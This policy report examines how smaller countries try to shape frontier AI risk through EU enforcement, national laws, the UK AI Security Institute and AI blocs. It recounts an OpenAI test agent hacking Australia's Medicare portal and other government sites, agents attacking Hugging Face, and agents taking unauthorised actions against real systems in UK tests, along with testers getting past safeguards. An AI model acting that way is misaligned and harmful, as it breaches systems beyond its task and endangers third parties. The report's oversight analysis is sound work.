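Leicht accepts that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to implement the Act, but he doubts whether the Commission would enforce it against a determined American company. He also questions whether the Code adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort that went into it.

The US has made the kind of threats he describes. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American technology companies. In November Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions. The State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship. One was Thierry Breton,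 a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms.

Those disputes mainly concerned online platforms, competition law and digital taxes, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier models. The EU also kept enforcing some of the disputed laws, fining Google almost €3 billion in September 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's tariff threat, and X €120 million in December. However, Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026) describes proposals to soften the EU's rules for online platforms under American tariff pressure. The threats may therefore have more influence on future laws than on individual fines.

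The delays to the AI Act give Leicht's argument less support than they might seem to. The EU postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later because technical standards were not ready and European leaders wanted to reduce costs for business. The duties for frontier models kept their original timetable, and the Commission began using its powers within a month of receiving them. This is some evidence that American pressure has not stopped enforcement, but sending questions is a weak test, because OpenAI can easily answer a questionnaire and so has no strong reason to ask Trump for help.

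An order to withdraw a flagship model would be much harder to enforce. OpenAI would lose European revenue, but European companies would lose a tool they rely on, and some would probably lobby against the order. The US could respond with tariffs or restrict access to other models, as it did for every foreign country in June 2026. Milder orders would be more likely to succeed, especially if they required something that American officials also wanted. Virkkunen pointed out that several US states are investigating the same incidents.

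In an open letter supporting the Act, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every power in it if necessary, including fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report about their compute and evaluation results. This proposal responds to a real weakness, because the AI Office cannot tell whether a company has followed its own safety plan if it has to rely on what the company reports.

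Soder and Prović (2025) similarly argued in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on political will and enforcement capacity. Schwab and colleagues think the published record can't yet settle Leicht's broader case against middle-power regulation. The record on EU enforcement is short, since the Commission had held its powers for only four months by the start of December.

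The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the November elections will make Washington more willing to discuss global rules, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American AI companies. Trump will still make most decisions on tariffs and visas while he is president.

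## What do national AI laws in smaller countries change?

Most countries have neither a market as large as the EU's nor a regulator with the AI Office's powers. Their AI rules mostly govern how local banks, courts and government departments use models that foreign companies built. Such rules can reduce harm at home, but they have done little so far to change how OpenAI or Moonshot trains a model. Australia plans to go further by introducing a law in 2027 that would bind frontier developers, partly because an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites.

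### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

In their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues compared rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society;
- testing models, or checking claims about them;
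- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from before the end of July 2026, containing 382 provisions in these areas.

The team also recorded where a jurisdiction had no rule, but only after a researcher had searched its official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites and an outside expert had checked the results. If the researcher could not finish the search, the team marked the area "coverage uncertain", so a blank in the data is fairly good evidence that no rule exists. But the team could have missed a rule written in Korean or Hebrew, because it relied on AI-assisted translation for both.

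Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

Very few jurisdictions legally require model developers to evaluate their models, even if Article 30 of South Korea's AI law counts as such a requirement. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one, but elsewhere in the paper they count Article 30.

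The mapping, a working paper, measures what the rules require, not whether anyone follows them. It uses a deliberately chosen sample and leaves out defence and national security. Its categories are based partly on EU law, which made the EU likely to score well.

### Why the rules rarely reach developers

A Peruvian regulator has no authority over OpenAI and little market leverage, but it can punish a Peruvian company that misuses ChatGPT. Governments therefore tend to regulate AI through bodies that already supervise local organisations. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, about four in five existed before they took on responsibility for AI.

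This approach can work well on local users of AI. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence, even though the guidance is not formally law. In Chile, an expert told the team that chatbots on shopping websites now identify themselves as AI because the consumer agency recommended it.

It works less well on dangers that come from the model itself. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban an ability, which a developer could test for before release. One prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking ability. Most of the testing provisions let companies assess themselves.

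Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can constrain American developers and concludes that middle powers should focus on how people deploy AI. Most of them already do. But deployment rules do not cover an agent that a foreign company is still testing in-house, as Australia discovered in 2026.

### South Korea, Japan and Brazil

South Korea has its own AI developers, so its government has more reason to regulate how they build models. Its 2025 Framework Act and a 2026 decree require AI businesses to assess and manage risks. The decree singles out models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have severe effects. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall outside this class but would normally face the EU's strictest duties, which start at 10^25.

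The Korean Act does not require companies to report serious incidents. As of July 2026, the government was consulting on a further rule for the largest models, which might fill part of this gap.

Japan had no binding rules for general-purpose AI when the mapping closed, but its 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers to show that their AI products pass certain tests before a government department uses them, and again after a major update. A Japanese expert told the team that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, Japan may get more compliance than its lack of binding law suggests, though only from companies that want government contracts.

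Brazil has more binding provisions than any jurisdiction in the mapping except the EU, but Brazil's are all in criminal, judicial or electoral rules. For example, courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and another rule covers people who distribute AI-made campaign material. A broader bill would put duties on developers, but it was still before the legislature in July, more than three years after its introduction.

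### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, by asking it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

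The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It also saw non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September.

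OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A legal deadline could have made OpenAI report the breach sooner, and a dedicated reporting office could have got the news to the prime minister's office faster, but neither would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later in September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

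OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI then changed some of its practices. Kwon said it now notifies affected organisations before it has all the facts. It also monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The monitoring evidently sped up the warning but did not prevent the breach.

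The faster notification is the clearest sign of Australian influence, because Kwon described it as a lesson from the Medicare case. The new monitoring is harder to credit to Australia, since OpenAI was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The evidence for both changes comes from OpenAI itself. If Australia caused them, it did so through public embarrassment and political pressure, because no Australian law required either.

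### What Australian law could and could not compel

Australian law bans computer intrusion, so police could in principle have investigated OpenAI. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the breach raised questions about whether the company had broken the law. But the Australian Federal Police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Prosecutors would probably struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

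OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A rule limited to leaks of personal data would probably not have required a report, because the agent apparently accessed none. Schwab and colleagues describe this gap as a common weakness when governments borrow reporting rules from privacy or financial law. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it leaks no personal data and interrupts no service.

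Australia also had no AI-specific law allowing officials to inspect OpenAI's test environment or order better containment. Officials could take their own portal offline and ask OpenAI for information.

### Australia's proposed law

Earlier in 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The government changed its policy before it knew about the breach. On 15 July it opened an office to design and legislate national AI standards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The breach therefore did not start the push for a new law, but it probably strengthened the parts on incidents and criminal liability.

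On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
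- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. This could remove the need to prove intent, because prosecutors would only have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. But by early December the government had not published a draft of the law or said which models it would cover or how large the penalties would be.

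The first duty on the list could affect training, which very few national laws outside the EU do. Australia would still depend on developers cooperating or fearing the loss of the Australian market. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting duty, but this is weak evidence that they would accept more demanding duties, such as delaying a training run.

Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since suggested giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train abroad could meet this requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. This is more practical than posting Australian officials in every laboratory, but those institutes would need similar access and would have to share what they find.

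The committee also recommended that regulators should not use a company's mandatory reports to penalise it. Companies might otherwise describe breaches as vaguely as they could, or avoid looking for them. This protection could let a careless developer escape penalties by reporting its own breaches, so the committee would still allow regulators to investigate independently and penalise the company based on what they find.

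The Australian government is also encouraging companies to train models in the country, which it believes would give it more "access and influence". Australian law would then apply directly to the data centre, although the developer could move its next training run elsewhere. Ministers who want that investment may hesitate to write strict rules.

### Local resilience

Australia can fix its own websites without OpenAI's agreement. Kwon said the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated", so better security might have stopped it. A secure portal would also help against criminals who run Kimi K3 on rented servers, since no reporting law would deter them.

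The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warns Australian agencies that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept brief outages so staff can fix flaws faster, and to make a named executive responsible for AI risks. In October the government took down and urgently patched several websites after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age.

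These measures reduce the damage a dangerous model can do in Australia, but they don't make the model less capable. They also work much better against hacking than against some other threats. For example, patching a website would not protect Australians from a disease that someone engineered abroad with a model's help.

### Do other governments copy these laws?

A small country's law could have a larger effect if other countries adopted it, but most of the copying that Schwab and colleagues found was of EU law. One expert described the Chilean government's AI bill as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, though experts don't expect the bill to advance in its current form. Other countries have also mainly borrowed the EU's approach to "high-risk" uses. None in the mapping has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name, although South Korea has something similar.

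There is no well-known case of the United States or China copying a smaller country's law on frontier AI. The closest parallel came in October 2023, when the United States apparently tried to match Dutch and Japanese export controls that it had pressed those countries to adopt. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in California's earlier SB 53, so any influence probably ran from the United States to South Korea.

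Australia's reporting rule might be easier for the United States to copy than a limit on training, because American officials are already considering mandatory incident reports. If OpenAI had to build a reporting system for Australia, it would find it harder to argue that a similar American requirement was impractical. But California already has a reporting rule, so members of Congress would probably look to Australia's only if it revealed incidents that California's had missed.

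## Does technical expertise give a smaller country influence?

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI allowed the tests although no British law required it to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported repairing safeguards after the institute found weaknesses, and most national AI laws have not achieved as much. But there is no well-documented case of the institute's findings delaying or stopping a release, and the White House can interrupt the institute's work by asking American companies to withhold their models.

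### What the institute has to offer

The UK set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The institute has more money than any other government agency that regularly tests frontier models, but its £66 million annual budget is roughly what the five American companies with the highest capital spending together invest in an hour.

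Developers have some reason to cooperate with government testers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test for certain national security dangers, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. OpenAI can ask a chemist whether a model's advice on nerve agents looks plausible, but it can't check the advice against secret weapons research. A good result from a respected tester may also reassure customers.

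Technical expertise doesn't help much if a company doesn't want to hear about problems with its models. The institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The institute also cannot order fixes or block a release. In September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

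### What its tests have found

In April 2026 the institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. It was the first model to finish the simulated attack on a company that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The institute has had trouble building tests that stay hard. It spent five months building one, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with secret research. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved it. The network had no human defenders and the testers had removed the models' usual safeguards, so a real company would be harder to attack with the public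 versions. Even so, the institute called its results a floor, because both models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

In July 2026 the institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its own capability tests. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen such events across ten runs. The institute may have picked those runs because something went wrong, so the rate may not be typical. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links the findings to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

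The nineteen events come from a body that doesn't sell AI, so they are useful evidence that the similar incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed were not only the result of careless engineers at those two companies. They also mean that even expert testers can put outsiders at risk. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. If they are right, a smaller country could contribute a lot to containment.

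Good testing is also getting more expensive. The institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, because a model given more computing power may get further (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A country with a tenth of the British budget could therefore run the same test with less computing power and wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

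### Did the findings change anything?

The most specific evidence comes from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product or retrained its filters. Anthropic wrote at the same time that the British and American institutes had found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that its filters missed them. Anthropic then redesigned the filters to deal with the whole class of attack.

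Both companies gain from looking responsive, and no outsider has published a full before-and-after test of these repairs. But the companies also admitted that their safeguards had failed, which makes their accounts more believable. It is harder to tell whether the repairs would have happened anyway, because both companies employ other testers who might have found the same weaknesses later.

The British government makes a broader but less informative claim. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its science department reports that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

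The institute has had a clearer effect on its own prime minister. On 30 November 2026 it published its directors' letter to Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

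Burnham cited the letter in Parliament that day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He had already pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The companies have not announced any change in response.

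The letter also describes a serious limit on what the institute can learn. Developers increasingly use their best models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. A tester who sees a model only shortly before launch will therefore miss some of the period when the model is helping to build its successor. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring models and on openness about automated research.

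### How Washington interrupted British access

When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Britain asked for an exemption. American officials replied that there was "zero chance" (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026). The order was broad enough to cover British testers, though it is unclear whether the institute's work on the models stopped.

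Anthropic then left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. This was the first time it had released a model without offering the institute early access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic has not publicly explained why.

Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had examined them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".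 The British had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a few weeks earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American testers had gone first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the June executive order already gave the US government a preview before any other "trusted partner".

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between press reports of the White House's request and reports of its reversal, so the real interruption may have been longer. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

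Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). The UK therefore seems to have persuaded the White House to change a policy within weeks, which few smaller countries have managed. But it only regained what it had before, and Washington gave up little. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

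### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with continuing access, so they might notice a dangerous ability while engineers are still training the model or using it in-house. That would fill the gap the British letter describes.

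The pledges leave the companies in control. Anthropic can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Evaluators would have more influence if they could publish warnings without the company's permission or send them straight to a regulator.

It is unclear whether any foreign government body will take part. At the end of November, Burnham was still offering the institute's help with independent evaluation, which suggests the institute did not yet have a permanent place inside the companies. American export law could also make participation harder. Under an order like the one in June, Anthropic would need a licence to show the model to a British evaluator, even in San Francisco.

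### The international network of institutes

Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including tests of whether models behave as safely in other languages as in English.

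Members also make agreements with each other. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information about frontier capabilities and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Other countries already wanted to learn from the UK because of its Mythos Preview results, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

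The network's most concrete effect on a leading state may be technical. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and evaluators in the United States use it. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 together. American officials evidently find British work useful, but neither example shows that it changed American policy.

Sharing lets Australia learn about models it could not afford to test properly, but if Washington stopped British testing again, Australia would lose that information too. Access through several institutes would not help if the US government again treated all foreigners alike, as it did in June.

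### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The British institute provides the staff who run the project.

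Because the report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, rival governments can support it more easily, but nobody can comply with it or break it. The United States backed the first edition. According to Bengio, it commented on drafts of the second but declined to endorse the final version.

The report's most plausible influence in a leading state was indirect. A group of experts advising California's governor cited it in 2025, and their advice helped shape SB 53. But the group drew on many other sources, and California lawmakers had been debating frontier AI since early 2024, so the state would probably have passed a similar law without the report.

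### Summits and the Singapore Consensus

| Meeting | What participants agreed | What a leading state or developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, recognised the risk of catastrophic harm. Several developers agreed to government testing before release. | The US announced its own institute that week. Some developers were slow to give the British access. |
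| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, with limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model. | Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft. |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, supported "inclusive and sustainable" AI. | The US refused to sign, as did the UK. |
| Singapore, April 2025 | More than 100 researchers, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on priorities for safety research. | No clear change. |
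| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Developers promised to share data on AI use and to test models in more languages. | The US signed but rejected global governance of AI. |

The Seoul summit probably had the most influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published safety plans, but Meta had not. At Seoul, the companies promised to publish plans by the Paris summit, and Meta published its plan a week before Paris began. The deadline is a more likely explanation for this timing than any law, since neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code existed yet. However, Meta wrote its own limits, and publishing them doesn't prove that it would stop training if it reached one.

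The effect of the Bletchley summit is harder to judge, because President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI two days earlier and the American institute might have appeared soon anyway. But the British invitation gave US officials a deadline for having something to announce. The summit also created the expectation of early testing that the UK institute still relies on.

The Singapore Consensus, which came out of the April 2025 meeting, covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It argues that competing companies and countries can share some of this work because an accident at one would harm the others too. Singapore could host the discussion partly because both American and Chinese researchers were willing to go there. That is a diplomatic advantage, but the document does not commit any company to spend money or change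 how it trains its models.

Hosting a summit gives a government the most influence when it can get companies to promise something specific by a certain date. It gives less when the leading states want different things from the summit. The Paris organisers emphasised investment and public benefits more than catastrophic risk, and the United States still did not sign the summit statement.

### Public money for safety research

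A government can also fund research on safety methods that developers may adopt voluntarily. Researchers can do this work without access to unreleased models, although they often work better with it. The British institute's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, announced grants to 60 projects in February 2026 (AI Security Institute). Its fund had grown to about £27 million, including money from OpenAI and other companies. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme on mathematically provable safety guarantees.

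Other countries spend less. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia set aside about A$30 million for its own. These sums also fund testing and staff, so only part of the money goes to research.

Small grants can still matter because frontier developers share an interest in some safety methods. If a university team in Toronto found a cheap way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, Anthropic and Moonshot could both use it without needing permission from Washington or Beijing. But a method that works on a small public model may fail on a frontier one, and a developer may ignore a method that makes its product slower.

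In the UK, OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering up to £200 million in model credits and access to a new £165 million programme on AI and biological threats, according to techUK. The credits could let British scientists do work they could not otherwise afford, but a government that depends on them may hesitate to publish a test result that embarrasses the developers. In her letter, Onwurah raised a related concern about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who took a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep his public post. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect the agency's independence.

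## Do smaller countries gain a say by joining a bloc or pooling resources?

Japan helped found an American-led AI bloc in December 2025. Six months later, the US government cut off Japan and every other foreign country from Anthropic's best models. China leads a rival bloc that offers training and wider access to AI. Neither bloc is known to require its members to make frontier models safer. Smaller countries could also pool their money to build their own AI, but they would control only those models, not OpenAI's or Moonshot's.

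### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. The US signed its founding declaration with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA (2026). Nine more signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026 (The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He notes that critics call it unfocused and centred on the US, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

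The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly about investment, infrastructure and fair trade. Its signatories also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technologies shaping the AI economy, but do not guarantee it. They call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security but set no standard that a system must meet.

The US has also used the bloc to argue against strict rules. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

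On 15 November, the US signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience.

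The group on security could eventually affect frontier AI risk. The signatories' definition of sensitive technology covers software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a military advantage, which probably includes a frontier model's parameters. If the group agreed on a strict security standard for data centres, thieves would find it harder to copy a model from a site in Abu Dhabi. But the Declaration contains no such standard, and no duty about how companies train, test or release models.

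### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's bloc is a formal international organisation based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organisation is not part of the United Nations system (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

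China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first founding member to approve it, out of 38 by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The organisation's aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). China's specific offers are mostly about access. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and China will set up centres to help other countries apply AI (Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*).

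KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the organization's launch that every nation needs "a seat at the table". Ethiopia is now a member, but its membership would affect frontier risk only if the members could decide something about China's models. No known provision requires Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to test a model before publishing its weights. The members might also not want to set rules for Chinese models, since many of them benefit from the free weights.

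### Kazakhstan's place in both blocs

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Chinese-led agreement three weeks later. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity to offer, and both sides are investing. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that the government signed a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

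The US has signalled that it may not tolerate this for long. The State Department said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for the technology. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that went further. In the draft, as Brookings describes it, the department tells the 35 signatories of the June statement that Pax Silica membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

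If the US forced Kazakhstan to choose sides, it could refuse to license Nvidia chips for the Kazakh data centres. China would struggle to replace them, because Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia. Kazakhstan can therefore work with both countries only while the US allows it. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, calls her country's position "very precarious".

The draft letter does not mention China, and Brookings points out that the letter's wording could also cover a project run by American allies. Japan and Germany might therefore have to consider whether building AI together would endanger their place in Pax Silica.

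Hedging can also be expensive for a country that nobody threatens. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends it mainly for countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the experts to make American, Chinese and domestic systems work together. Even they may arouse suspicion on all sides. A Japanese ministry that hedged could switch suppliers if it lost access to one, but this would not make any supplier's model safer.

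### Alignment with the United States

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks middle powers should side with the US in exchange for access to frontier AI. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could let the US dominate the world economically and militarily. But the US needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so Davidson wants them to demand access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

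He hopes this would keep them economically relevant. An AI model needs factories, skilled workers and customer relationships to produce most of its value, and most of these are outside the US. If several AI companies also compete on price, much of the profit from AI could go to a German manufacturer rather than to OpenAI.

Davidson suggests that middle powers could secure access by hosting data centres for frontier developers, investing in those companies, and using their models so widely that a cutoff would be costly. They would also need a credible alternative, which he thinks can only be China. If the US refused access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

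A milder threat would be to switch to open-weight models and open chip designs, as Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes for an alliance such as India, France and Japan. This would be easier to carry out, but it would worry Washington less if American models were far ahead.

This part of the plan is about access, and it could slightly increase frontier risk because new data centres and foreign revenue would help developers train larger models. Experience suggests that loyalty doesn't guarantee access. On 16 November, a day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US announced new licence requirements for advanced chips going there, despite Singapore's membership of Pax Silica.

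The second part of Davidson's plan is for middle powers to insist, while they still have leverage, that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to attack them or take away their independence. The US might agree because this would not limit how rich it could become.

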